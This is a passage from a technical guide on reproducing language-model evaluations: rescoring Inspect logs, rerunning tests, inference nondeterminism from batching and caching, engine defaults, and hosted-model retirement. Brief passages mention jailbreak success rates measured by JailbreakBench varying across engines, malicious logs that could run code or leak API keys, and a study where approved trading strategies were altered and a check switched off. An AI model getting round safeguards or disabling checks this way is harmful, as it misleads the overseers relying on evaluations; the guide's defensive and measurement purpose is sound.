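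To recalculate the average, a reader needs the mark for every item and the rule for combining them. If the result matches the published score, the arithmetic was right, although individual marks may still be wrong. If it doesn't match, the two calculations may have used different denominators. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one item on which the scorer failed with an error, and one on which the scorer couldn't read the judging model's verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it counts only the two items that received a mark. In the arithmetic test, the model missed 36 of 200 items. If the scorer had failed on 10 of those 36 instead of marking them incorrect, the reported score would rise from 82 to 86.3 percent (164 of 190).

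A reviewer can also correct a single mark by hand. Inspect keeps the old mark, lets the reviewer record a name and a reason, and recalculates the average. Changing one item from wrong to right would raise the score from 82 to 82.5 percent. If the test uses its own formula for the average, Inspect stops with an error unless it has the task file that defines the formula. The task file therefore belongs in the archive even if nobody plans to rerun the test.

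### Rescoring stored replies

The command `inspect score` applies a scorer to the replies in a log. By default it uses the scorer from the original run, but the user can name another:

```
inspect score logs/shop-arithmetic.eval --scorer answer_line.py
```

UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes two easily confused settings. The option `--overwrite` replaces the log file, while `--action overwrite` replaces the old scores inside it. Inspect's safer defaults create a new file with "-scored" in its name and put the new scores beside the old ones, so a reader can compare them item by item. Evaluators who are still developing a scorer can run the test with `--no-score` and add the scores later.

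Verma measured how much the choice of extraction rule can matter. Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 GSM8K mathematics questions once, with a limit of 512 tokens per reply. Verma then applied three rules to exactly the same text:

| Extraction rule | Correct answers | Score | What Verma observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% | Found some answers that came after the marker |
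| Number after the marker #### | 1,159 | 87.87% | Missed answers that were not at the marker |
| Loose search for phrases and equals signs | 720 | 54.59% | Sometimes picked a number from an intermediate step |

The scores differ by up to 35.78 percentage points, although the model produced only one set of replies. The loose rule rejected at least 472 replies that the last-number rule accepted. In the pencil problem, such a rule could take 48 from the step "12 × 4 = 48" and mark a correct reply wrong.

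The last-number rule did best here, but it would still fail on a reply that ends with a remark about boxes of 12. Verma doesn't recommend it for every test and advises checking any rule against a sample marked by hand.

With the full replies, an evaluator can correct the 54.59 percent figure with one command. If the evaluator had kept only the answers extracted by the loose rule, they would have had to run the model again.

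Stored replies could also help explain a discrepancy in Verma's results. In the output-limit experiment, the same model scored 92.04 percent on the same questions with the same 512-token limit, higher than under any of the three rules. The prompts or the extraction rule may have differed. Anyone with both sets of replies could apply one rule to both and see whether the scores still differ.

The log also needs the scorer's version, because a scorer can change without changing its name. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), a release on October 6 fixed a fault in two of Inspect's built-in scorers, exact and f1. They had given full marks whenever normalization left the target empty, which could happen if the target contained only characters that the scorer removes before comparing answers. Rescoring an old log with the new release could therefore lower the score, even though the replies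 and the command had not changed.

Rescoring cannot recover an answer that the model never wrote. Verma compared reply limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens on 512 of the GSM8K questions. With the higher limit, 197 wrong answers became right and no right answers became wrong. Most of those 197 answers were presumably missing from the shorter replies, so a better extraction rule would have recovered few of them.

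Stored text may also be insufficient for multiple-choice tests. Some scorers compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D instead of reading its answer. Verma tried four configurations with one model on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Three gave scores between 75.2 and 77.2 percent, but the other gave 21.1 percent because it took the letter's probability from a position where the model didn't reliably put the answer. To investigate a fault like this from a log, a reader needs the probabilities as well as the text. UK AISI's *Options* lists a setting, `--top-logprobs`, that requests up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but the evaluator has to choose it before the run.

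If the scorer is a judging model, the user can choose a different judge when rescoring. UK AISI gives an example that applies four judges to the same log. If their scores differ widely, the published result depends heavily on the choice of judge. Reading some of the replies is still worthwhile when the scores agree, because the judges may all be making the same mistake.

### Resuming an interrupted run

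If a network failure stops the arithmetic test after 120 items, the evaluator can continue it with `inspect eval-retry` and the name of the log. Inspect reuses the completed items, runs the remaining 80 and writes a new log. The retry needs the same task code and model access as the original run. A successful retry completes the test but doesn't check the earlier answers. If the model is hosted, its provider might have changed it before the retry, so the evaluator should keep both logs and their dates.

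Inspect needs a stable identifier for each item to match the old items to the new ones. If the items have no identifiers, Inspect numbers them in order. If the task file also shuffles the items differently each time, Inspect would treat numbers 1 to 120 as finished and run whatever items now have numbers 121 to 200. On average, the model would already have answered 48 of those 80 items, and another 48 items would never reach it. The log would still contain 200 marks and look complete.

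Inspect prevents this if the task uses Inspect's own shuffle function, by issuing a warning and starting the items over. It can't detect other ways of shuffling. Giving every item a permanent identifier in the data file solves the problem and makes it easier to compare two runs item by item.

The number of items that a retry can reuse depends partly on how many were running at once, because Inspect writes completed items to the log less often when many are in progress. If an evaluator runs all the items of a 100-item test at once, a retry after an interruption may have very few to reuse.

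### Running the whole test again

Inspect can turn the log of a finished run into a settings file for a new one:

```
inspect eval shop_arithmetic.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna
inspect log export-config logs/shop-arithmetic.eval > shop-settings.yaml
inspect eval --run-config shop-settings.yaml
```

The first command runs the test and writes the log, the second exports the configuration, and the third reruns the test with that configuration. The exported file contains the task, the tested model, any models in special roles such as judge, the text generation settings, the solver and the general evaluation settings. Inspect takes these from the log, so the evaluator doesn't have to remember the original command.

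An SPSS user does something similar by pasting commands into a syntax file and adding that file to a production job. The syntax file contains the analysis itself, whereas Inspect's exported file is closer to the job's .spj file, which lists the syntax files and runtime values but not the commands. A colleague who receives only shop-settings.yaml can see which test to run but may not have the test itself.

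| What a rerun needs | What the exported file provides | What else to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Task code | The name of the task | The code, at its exact Git version |
| Test items and targets | Only the task that loads them | A copy of the data |
| Scorer and set-up steps | Only the task that defines them | The code for both, with its version |
| Inspect and other packages | Settings for them, but not the software | A list of exact versions, or a software image |
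| Tested model and judge | Their names and settings | The weights if they are public, otherwise the name of a snapshot |

Inspect has no command-line option to replace a task's test items or scorer in a new run. According to UK AISI's *Task Configuration*, a user who wants to change them without editing the task has to write a short Python script with the function `task_with()`. If the original evaluator replaced the scorer this way, a rerun from the exported file would presumably use the task's usual scorer, so the archive should include the script too.

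Settings on the colleague's computer can also affect the rerun. Inspect reads defaults from a .env file in the current folder or a folder above it, and these defaults could supply values that the exported file leaves out. Any option in the launch command overrides the exported file. After the rerun, the colleague should compare the settings in the two logs before comparing the scores.

Other tools let evaluators specify more of the software. In *Running Evaluations*, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives a sample configuration that identifies the package of test tasks by its exact Git version, so anyone who uses the file will get the same version of that package. But the sample names the model only as gpt-4o-mini, without a snapshot date. The configuration for Inspect Flow, a separate tool from Meridian Labs, can also list the packages an evaluation depends on.

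A configuration file can also leave a decision to the program. A sample in *Configuration Files*, the documentation of another widely used harness, lm-evaluation-harness, sets the batch size (the number of requests processed together) to "auto". The same file can then result in different batch sizes on different computers, so the record should include the size each run used.

Even with the same task code, a new version of Inspect can change the test. The October releases include several examples:

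- Some evaluations with images now send the text and images in a different order, and UK AISI warns that their scores may shift on a rerun.
- The dataset option `shuffle=0` now shuffles the items, with 0 as the seed.
- Inspect now accepts a setting for counting tokens that it had previously rejected in its own exported files.

A rerun is safest with the Inspect version named in the log. An evaluator who wants to use a newer version can first rescore the old replies with it to check whether the scorer has changed.

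A rerun can show that the recorded settings are enough for someone else to get a similar score, but only if the evaluator decided in advance how close the scores must be.

### Logs from strangers

Logs are mostly safe to open in current versions of Inspect. Since release 0.3.286, on October 28, 2026, Inspect doesn't run any file named in a log when a user reads the log, recalculates its average or edits its scores, unless the user explicitly allows it.

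Retrying and rescoring are riskier. UK AISI points out that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it. When a user retries a run, Inspect executes the task file, solver and scorers named in the log, and may download some of the task's settings from an online repository. It also uses the model address recorded in the log. A malicious log could therefore make Inspect run harmful code, or send the test questions, and possibly the user's API key, to a server controlled by the log's author.

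UK AISI's *inspect score* gives a similar warning about rescoring. If the user names a scorer with `--scorer`, Inspect doesn't import the task file, but it still uses the models recorded in the log. As of release 0.3.287, on October 31, the command no longer imports a file listed as a scorer in a log, and it prints what it loads from the log. UK AISI still advises users to rescore only logs they trust.

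An auditor often has to check logs submitted by people who benefit from a good score. The auditor can rescore these logs with the submitters' code on an isolated computer that has no passwords, API keys or internet access. This works well for a fixed scoring rule but not for a hosted judge model, which the isolated computer can't reach. The auditor can instead score the replies in the log with their own program. This takes more work, but it avoids running the submitters' code and provides an independent check of the scorer.

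An SPSS syntax file from a stranger deserves caution too, since it can include Python code. But it is usually short enough to read before running, whereas an Inspect log can be several gigabytes and may refer to the code without including it.

### Replaying stored responses

Some programs store every response from the model and can later run again using those responses instead of calling the model. In the arithmetic test, the program would reach the pencil question, read the stored reply ending in "ANSWER: 39" and continue as before. This can repeat the whole run exactly, which helps find faults in the surrounding program. It doesn't test the model again, and it would give the same answer even if the provider had since withdrawn the model.

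*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) presents a system that can replay its runs this way. The system looks for repeated mistakes in an AI agent's answers and has a model write a correction, usually to the agent's prompt. It keeps the correction only if accuracy doesn't fall on 100 held-out questions from LongMemEval-S, a test of how well a model uses information from long chat histories.

In five runs, the final accuracy on the 100 questions rose by between 1 and 10 percentage points. Some of this could be chance, because a hosted model can answer the same question differently on another day. Replaying a run returns the same answers every time, so it can't be used to measure this variation. Nakajima estimated the variation at 2 to 4 points by comparing the starting scores of different runs. Asking the model the same questions several times would give a better estimate but would cost more.

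Nakajima says the published files include the result for each question and the analysis scripts, so anyone can recalculate the reported statistics. The files don't include the stored responses, which Nakajima offers to release on request. Without them, an outsider can't replay the runs and would have to call the model again, which might produce different answers.

For two earlier runs, Regimes had saved only the overall change in accuracy, a gain of 4 points in one and 3 in the other. In a later run with a gain of 8 points, the saved results show that the corrections fixed 10 answers and spoiled 2. On 100 questions, a gain of 4 points could mean 4 answers fixed and none spoiled, or 20 fixed and 16 spoiled, which would worry a user much more. Nobody can recover these counts for the earlier runs, even by replaying the event logs, because the program hadn't logged the results for individual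 questions. Nakajima has since changed it to do so.

An evaluator can also replay responses by accident. Like AuditKIT, Inspect can reuse stored results to save money, so anyone who wants a real rerun should check that this feature is off.

### Finding the right files

A complete archive can still be hard to use if nobody can tell which file is which. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with QuantHarness, a system in which AI agents turn written requests into trading strategies and test them on past market data. For each of 44 records from 30 tasks, a language model acting as auditor had to find the required files and return their locations and hashes. A program then tried to replay the record from those files.

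| Files available to the auditor | Required evidence found | Records replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Organised by stage, with links and an index | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files, with numbers instead of descriptive names | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

A patient person with more time could probably have replayed some of the records with numbered files, even though the auditor replayed none. The auditor could make only 12 lookups per record, and it could request several files in one lookup only if they were organised. The program also would not start a replay if any necessary file was missing. But human auditors have limited time too, and an index takes little effort to make.

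The replays were less strict than an exact replay of a model's text. The program reran the strategy's code and checked whether it passed the same tests, but didn't require the same trades or financial results. It also reused the saved verdict of the model that had reviewed the strategy.

A replay could also succeed when the original run had gone wrong. In 14 of the 44 records, the team had altered the strategy after its approval and switched off the check that would have caught the change. The replays correctly reproduced the acceptance of those altered strategies.

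An Inspect log keeps the replies, targets and marks in fixed places, so an evaluator mainly needs an index of the files outside the log. For the arithmetic test, this index could be a short text file that lists the task code, data file, package list and software image, with the name, purpose and hash of each.

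## When the model, the software or the hardware has changed

An evaluator can rerun a task with the same model weights, code and settings and still get different replies. This can happen even at temperature zero on the same computer, and a new inference engine or a different processor makes it more likely. If a provider hosts the model, the provider may also have withdrawn it.

### How the order of addition can change a reply

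Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, the last digit differs here:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

Language models usually work with 16-bit numbers, which hold only a few significant digits. Suppose a computer could keep only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,000, because 1,004 needs a fourth digit, and adding 4 three times in a row would still give 1,000. If it added the three 4s first, it would get 12, and adding that to 1,000 would give 1,012, which it would round to 1,010.

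A model does a huge number of additions to compute a score for every possible next token, and at temperature zero the engine picks the token with the highest score. Suppose that in the pencil problem "Ana" scores 14.2501 and "She" scores 14.2500. A slightly different sum earlier in the calculation can put "She" ahead. Each later token depends on the tokens before it, so the rest of the reply can also differ, though it may still end with 39.

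*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common reply appeared only 78 times, so the 992 must have diverged again later.

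Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model's replies to the same prompt vary mainly because of changes in batch size, the number of requests that the engine processes together. With a small batch, the engine may divide one long sum among several processor cores to keep them all busy. With a large batch, it can give each core whole sums of its own, so the order of addition can change with batch size. The lab says the popular explanation, that a graphics processor adds the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong for language models. The calculations that produce a token's score normally use the same order every time they receive the same input. On a shared server, batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, so a prompt sent at noon may get a different reply from the same prompt sent at night.

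### Measurements of batches, backends and caches

Verma tested whether batching changes a model's reply, using one prompt and Qwen3-8B. Verma ran the prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and in a batch of 128 mixed prompts. Only the reply from the batch of 8 differed from the reply to the prompt alone, starting at the 58th token. But when Verma repeated the series five times, Qwen3-8B gave the same text in every batch. A batch can therefore change a reply, but testing one prompt reveals little about how often this happens.

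In a larger test, Xin, Feng and colleagues (*Detent*, 2026) changed only the load on a server running SGLang, a widely used inference engine. The model's answer changed on 33 of the 1,319 GSM8K mathematics questions, or 2.5 percent.

Some models may be more sensitive than others. In Verma's repeated series, gpt-oss-20b gave between three and four different texts for the same prompt. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of its network, so a tiny numerical difference could send a token to a different part. This might explain the variation, but Verma did not record the routes, and the models also differed in other ways.

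Verma found much larger effects from two other components, the attention backend and prefix caching. The attention backend is the code that calculates how each token relates to earlier ones. FlashAttention and FlashInfer, two such backends, do the same mathematics but can arrange the sums differently. With prefix caching, the engine stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way. In the arithmetic test, the engine could reuse its work on the instructions that begin all 200 prompts.

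| What changed between the two runs | Model | Prompts with different text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Qwen3-8B | 0.86% |
| Attention backend | Qwen3-8B | 52.0% |
| Attention backend | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% |
| Attention backend | Mistral-7B | 43.0% |
| Prefix caching on or off | Qwen3-8B | 51.5% |
| Prefix caching on or off | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.5% |
| Prefix caching on or off | Mistral-7B | 30.0% |

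All these runs used GSM8K questions, temperature zero and version 0.11.0 of the vLLM engine. The backend comparisons used 256 prompts and a limit of 256 tokens per reply, and the caching comparisons used 200 prompts and a limit of 128. The backend effect persisted when the limit was raised to 512 tokens, at 55.1 percent for Qwen3-8B. The first visible difference typically came around the 224th character, so someone who compared only the opening sentences of two logs could easily miss it.

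The percentages may not hold for other engines, versions or tasks. But the 0.86 percent for unchanged reruns is a useful control, because it makes ordinary variation between runs an unlikely explanation for the other percentages.

An engine can choose its attention backend automatically, so the settings file may not name it. An evaluator should copy the name from the engine's start-up messages into the run record. Recording only that the cache was on is not enough, because its contents depend on what the server did before. If an evaluator runs the arithmetic test twice without restarting the server, the instructions may already be in the cache for the second run. Restarting the server before each run avoids this. Switching the cache off also works but can be slow. In one of Verma's tests with a long shared beginning, caching raised the number of tokens per second by 74 percent.

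### The same weights in different engines

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five inference engines with Hugging Face's transformers library, which served as the reference. They ran five models on four tests, with the same weights, the same type of processor, temperature zero and one request at a time. The largest difference was in the GSM8K scores of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model:

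| Software | Score |
|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47% |
| vLLM | 78.32% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% |
| SGLang | 78.24% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% |
| Ollama | 61.87% |

The six scores span 16.60 percentage points, but four of them are within a quarter of a point of each other. Ollama's result is especially odd because, as *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) notes, Ollama is a wrapper around llama.cpp, which scored 78.24 percent.

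Pape and colleagues traced most of the gap to two of Ollama's defaults. Ollama added a marker for the beginning of the text, although the team had already prepared the complete prompt and set Ollama to use it unchanged. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.35 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens already in the text. This is a poor default for arithmetic. In the pencil problem, a model has to write 48 at the end of "12 × 4 = 48" and again at the start of "48 − 9". Switching the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. The two gains add up to more than the gap, so they presumably overlap.

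Like an SPSS user's personal settings, these defaults are easy to correct once someone knows about them. But a log of the prompt's text would not show the marker. An evaluator who runs a model locally can catch it by saving the token IDs that the engine passed to the model for at least one item.

Smaller differences remain when the defaults have no effect. Neither the marker nor the penalty affected the overall scores of Qwen3 4B. Yet on GPQA, a test with 198 difficult science questions, its score ranged from 34.81 percent with vLLM to 38.89 percent with llama.cpp, a difference of about eight questions. On GSM8K, its scores stayed within 0.38 points of each other. An evaluator who changes engines can therefore expect larger differences on some tests than on others, but can't predict whether scores will rise or fall, because Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimisation that consistently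 raised or lowered them.

They also found a case in which the order of parallel work does matter. When two tokens have exactly the same score, the reference software always picks the lower-numbered one, but LMDeploy picked whichever its parallel code happened to select. Changing this rule lowered the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA by 3.54 points, or seven questions.

Safety test results can also vary with the engine. JailbreakBench measures how often prompts designed to get around a model's safety training succeed, and for the DeepSeek model this rate varied by 8.9 percentage points across engines. A developer who tests a model in one engine and releases it in another may therefore be relying on a rate that is wrong for the released version.

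Readers of published research often can't tell which engine ran the model. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 conference papers and found 9,018 in which researchers had run models on their own machines. Of the 2,257 papers without code, 36 percent named the engine. For the rest, the team could inspect 5,638 GitHub repositories that still contained code, and 32 percent of those had no file listing the required software.

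### Batch-invariant computation

Thinking Machines Lab proposed batch-invariant computation as a remedy for the effect of batches. The engine adds the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever other requests are in the batch.

Suppose the engine has to add up contributions from 1,000 earlier tokens. Normally it splits them into as many pieces as it needs to keep the processor busy, perhaps four pieces of 250 when there are few requests and two of 500 when there are more. In the batch-invariant version, the piece size is fixed at, say, 256, so the engine makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232 however many requests there are. With this method, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

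The batch-invariant versions of vLLM were slower, though. The normal version took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 shorter replies from Qwen3-8B, while the first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42.

SGLang's developers built on this work, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, and vLLM has a batch-invariant mode too. The user switches it on before starting vLLM:

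```
export VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1
```

The slowdown can still be considerable. In tests by Xin and colleagues with two larger models on four processors, SGLang's repeatable-output mode took between 1.59 and 6.34 times as long per token as the normal settings, and vLLM's took between 2.83 and 10.3 times as long. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding one request that needs repeatable output cut the speed of a whole batch by 56 percent. An evaluator who shares a server with colleagues should probably use a separate machine for runs that need repeatable output.

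Newer systems are much faster. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines already add numbers in a fixed order, and that results vary because the engine switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, prevents the switching and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the normal settings. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch constant, which added 5.4 to 6.9 percent to the running time. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape by padding and handled 15 to 324 percent more work than batch-invariant code in the same time. All three systems were measured by their own developers, so evaluators should time a small sample of their own test before choosing one.

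The modes in vLLM and SGLang also work better for some models than for others. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) varied the batch, the division of the prompt into chunks and the use of the cache, and checked whether the token scores stayed identical to the last bit. It also compared scores from the original generation with scores the engine calculated by reading the finished text. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, both engines' modes failed some comparisons of every kind. In one set-up, vLLM's mode matched in 193 of 296 batch comparisons. A mismatch in the last bit often leaves the text unchanged, so these failures may not have changed any replies.

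vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as still in beta and lists the models for which the developers have checked it. The list includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. To check an unlisted model, an evaluator can send the same 50 prompts one at a time and in a large batch, and compare the replies.

Even a perfect batch-invariant mode doesn't guarantee the same text on another type of processor or with another version of the software. To replay a run exactly years later, the evaluator would need the original software image and type of processor. The image is easy to store, but the processor may be hard to rent by then, and keeping one for a single test would rarely be worth the money.

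### Names and snapshots of hosted models

Some hosted model names are aliases, which can move from one snapshot to the next. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* describes Gemini aliases that switch automatically to each new stable version. Two runs with the same alias can therefore test different models even if their settings files are identical.

An undated model name can be either an alias or a fixed snapshot. From generation 4.6 on, Anthropic uses undated names such as claude-sonnet-4-6 for fixed snapshots of its Claude models, and says that it does not update their weights or configuration. In earlier generations, an undated name such as claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the newest dated snapshot. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved these aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release.

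Someone who used an alias can reliably find out which model it stood for only at the time of the run, because the alias might point to a different model a year later. Anthropic's *Get a Model* documents a request that takes an alias and returns the model's ID. A script can send this request at launch and save the ID in the run record.

### Notice and retirement

Providers eventually retire snapshots too. These examples come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent page from OpenAI:

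| Snapshot | Notice | Last day | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 days |
| claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 60 days |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 6 months |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 3 months |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. It may give less notice if safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster. The notice for GPT-4.1 is three months, although OpenAI seems to promise six in its policy, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference on its page.

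The first and third snapshots in the table lasted 14 and 16 months, going by the dates in their names. The EU Code of Practice requires companies to keep descriptions of their evaluations for ten years. For most of that time, outsiders may have a description of a test but no way to run the model that was tested.

Names with "latest" in them can disappear as well. OpenAI's *Deprecations* has a notice from May 8, 2026, for gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest.

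Requests to a model fail after its last day, which is better than unknowingly receiving answers from a different model. Both companies recommend a replacement, but running the old test on it measures a different model. OpenAI's list of models includes a shutdown date for some of them, so a script can check the date and warn the evaluator. The notice period is a good time to run the test on the old model once more and save the full replies and raw messages. Running the replacement on the same items in the same week helps later readers relate the old scores to the new ones.

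If a hosted model scored the replies, its provider may retire it too, and an evaluator who has kept all the replies may then be unable to rescore them with the original judge. The evaluator can choose a new judge, but should first run it on replies the old judge has already scored and check how often the two agree.

A model can sometimes still be used after its developer retires it. Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's platform set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a model that Anthropic has retired may remain available there for a while. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model is shut down. Google describes its own retired models as permanently deactivated.

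Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of its models for the long term and hopes to make past models available again. It acknowledges that researchers can no longer use a model in comparative studies once they lose access to it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models public. Preserved weights make a future rerun possible in principle, but an outsider still depends on the company to run them. OpenAI's page on retirements doesn't mention preserving weights.

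### Changes behind a fixed name

A fixed snapshot still shares its servers with other customers' requests, so its replies can vary from hour to hour. The provider might also change the engine, the processors or the filters that check prompts and replies. Suppose a chemistry test has 200 questions, and a new filter blocks six that the model used to answer correctly. The score falls by three percentage points although the weights are the same. A reader can spot this in the log if it contains the full replies, because refusals look different from wrong answers.

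Pape and colleagues recommend that evaluators of hosted models record the provider, the exact model name, the date, all the settings, and any system fingerprint, a code some providers send to identify the current set-up. They also recommend repeating important tests and treating the results as true for their date. An evaluator could also run the same 50 items every month. A sudden change in the scores would suggest that the provider had changed something, but would not show what it was.

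A router passes each request on to one of several providers, so the first 100 items of a test might go to one provider and the rest to another with a different engine. The log should therefore record the provider for every request and any retries.

Providers sometimes withdraw settings instead of models. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and requests that include it now return an error. With older API versions, the setting still works on some earlier models, but Claude 4.7 and later models accept only the default value. According to Anthropic's release notes, version 2.0.0 of its Python library uses the new API version by default, so an evaluator who updates the library and reruns an old test at temperature zero may get an error. If the evaluator deletes the setting to avoid the error, the model runs at its default temperature, which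 changes the test. The run record should include the API and library versions so that a colleague can try those versions first.

Material an evaluator keeps on a provider's platform can disappear as well. OpenAI set November 30, 2026, as the closing date for its hosted evaluation tools and the prompts users had stored on its servers. If a task file referred to one of these prompts by its ID, the prompt's text is lost after that date unless someone copied it.

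### Agents and their surroundings

An agent's result also depends on its environment. In Inspect's flag-finding example, a small numerical difference can change one token, and the model may then issue a different command on its isolated machine, see different files and produce a very different execution trace. Agents also tend to use the prefix cache heavily, since each turn normally repeats the whole conversation so far. Switching the cache off to make the text more repeatable would therefore make agent runs particularly slow.

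The software on the isolated machine can change between runs. Many tests set up the machine from a container image, which holds an operating system and programs. Like a model alias, an image's name can refer to different versions over time. For example, python:3.12 refers to a newer image after each small update. An image's hash always refers to the same image, but the registry that holds the image may delete it, so the archive needs a copy. If the agent installs packages from the internet during the test, it will normally get the newest versions. An agent that solved a task in March could fail in September because a package had renamed a function. A local store of packages prevents this, as long as it contains everything the agent might reasonably try to install.

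Websites are harder to preserve. Suppose the task is to find a museum's opening hours, and the target answer is 10 to 5. If the museum now opens at 9, a correct answer will count as wrong. The evaluator can save the relevant pages and let the agent search only those, which makes the test repeatable but easier than searching the live web. For a test on the live web, the log should include the text of every page the agent read, so that a reader can check whether the answer was right on that day.

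Replaying saved tool results has a similar limit. It works only until the agent issues a command that it did not issue the first time, because no result was saved for that command.

Tools that a provider hosts can also change or be shut down. Google shut down a preview of its Antigravity agent on October 5, 2026, and published a comparison with its successor. The commands for running code and searching the web stayed the same. But the same search command can return different pages, so an evaluator shouldn't treat the two agents as equivalent just because those commands match.

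A time limit gives an agent fewer turns on a slower server, which is easy to overlook because the limit seems unrelated to the model's ability. An agent with 30 minutes for a task gets 90 turns if each takes 20 seconds, but only 45 if each takes 40 seconds. The server might be slower because it is busy, or because the evaluator switched on a batch-invariant mode to make the test more repeatable. A limit on turns or tokens avoids this problem. When a test needs a time limit, the log should record the number of turns and the time per turn.

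Memory can matter in the same way. Suppose an agent must compile a program that needs 3 gigabytes. The agent succeeds with 4 gigabytes, but with 2 the operating system stops the compiler. The agent may then see only the word "Killed" and spend its remaining turns looking for a mistake in the code. The scorer logs the task as failed and counts it in the average, just as it would if the model had written bad code. Running many tasks at once on one machine can cause the same failure, so the record should include how many ran together.

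An evaluator can measure these effects the way Verma tested reply limits, by raising the time and memory allowed for a sample of tasks until the score stops rising. If doubling the memory turns several failures into successes, the original score depended partly on the hardware.

### What can be pinned

To pin a component is to fix it at an exact version or value. The table covers the components above.

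| Component | Can the evaluator pin it? | What remains possible if the original is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the evaluator holds | Yes, by keeping the files and their hashes | Reading and rescoring the log |
| Inference engine and attention backend | Yes, with a software image and a record of the settings | A rerun in another engine, after checking its defaults and the prompt's tokens |
| Type of processor | Only while someone can supply it | A rerun on another type, probably with some different text |
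| Batch | Yes on the evaluator's own server, no on a shared one | Several reruns, to see how much the results vary |
| Prefix cache | Yes, by switching it off or starting with an empty one | A rerun with a different cache, probably with some different text |
| Model alias | No, but the evaluator can record the snapshot behind it | A rerun with that snapshot, if the record names it |
| Hosted snapshot | Only until the provider retires it | Reading and rescoring, and sometimes a rerun on another platform |
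| Hosted judging model | Only until the provider retires it | Rescoring with a new judge, after comparing it with the old marks |
| Provider's engine and filters | No | A new run with its own date |
| API version and settings | Only while the provider supports them | A changed test, which the evaluator should report as such |
| Container image and packages | Yes, with stored copies | A rebuilt environment, after checking that the tasks still work |
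| Websites and hosted tools | Only as saved pages and results | Reading the execution trace, or a new test on the current web |
| Time and memory limits | Yes, though a slower server allows fewer turns in the same time | A rerun with generous limits, which may give a higher score |

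## Deciding whether a rerun agrees with the logged result

Deciding whether a rerun agrees with the log is usually easy in SPSS, because the same data, commands, settings and version should give the same numbers. With a model, the evaluator first has to choose what counts as agreement.

### Comparing SPSS tables

If an article reports a regression coefficient as 0.42, a rerun agrees with it when the new coefficient is between 0.415 and 0.425. A colleague who has the original output can compare more digits. According to a reply to 中山 (2024) in *I would like to know the result displayed with the maximum number*, SPSS calculates the numbers in its tables to about 16 significant figures and rounds them only for display. The user can double-click a table and change the format to see more digits.

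SPSS can also do the comparison itself. IBM's *Output Management System* can save output as data files, and the *COMPARE DATASETS* command compares two data files row by row and flags the rows that differ. The command has no option for a rounding tolerance, so an analyst who wants to ignore tiny differences should first round the values in both files to, say, six decimals.

Some differences are too large to come from rounding. In *SPSS versions 25 and 29 produce different GENLIN output?*, Dragotta (2023) reports running the same regression command on the same data in both versions and getting somewhat different odds ratios. Someone replied that new defaults, better algorithms or bug fixes might explain the difference, but nobody in the thread established the cause.

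### Three standards of agreement

An evaluator can require a rerun to produce identical bytes, the same mark on each item, or the same average within a stated margin. A rerun can fail one of these standards and easily pass another. Verma gave three models 1,000 GSM8K mathematics questions at temperature zero, in five groups of 200, with prefix caching off and then on.

| Model | Replies with different text | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Change in score |
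|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0 points |

For Qwen3-8B, about 469 replies had different text, but only about 29 had a different mark. Those changes almost cancelled out, with 15 answers getting worse and 14 getting better.

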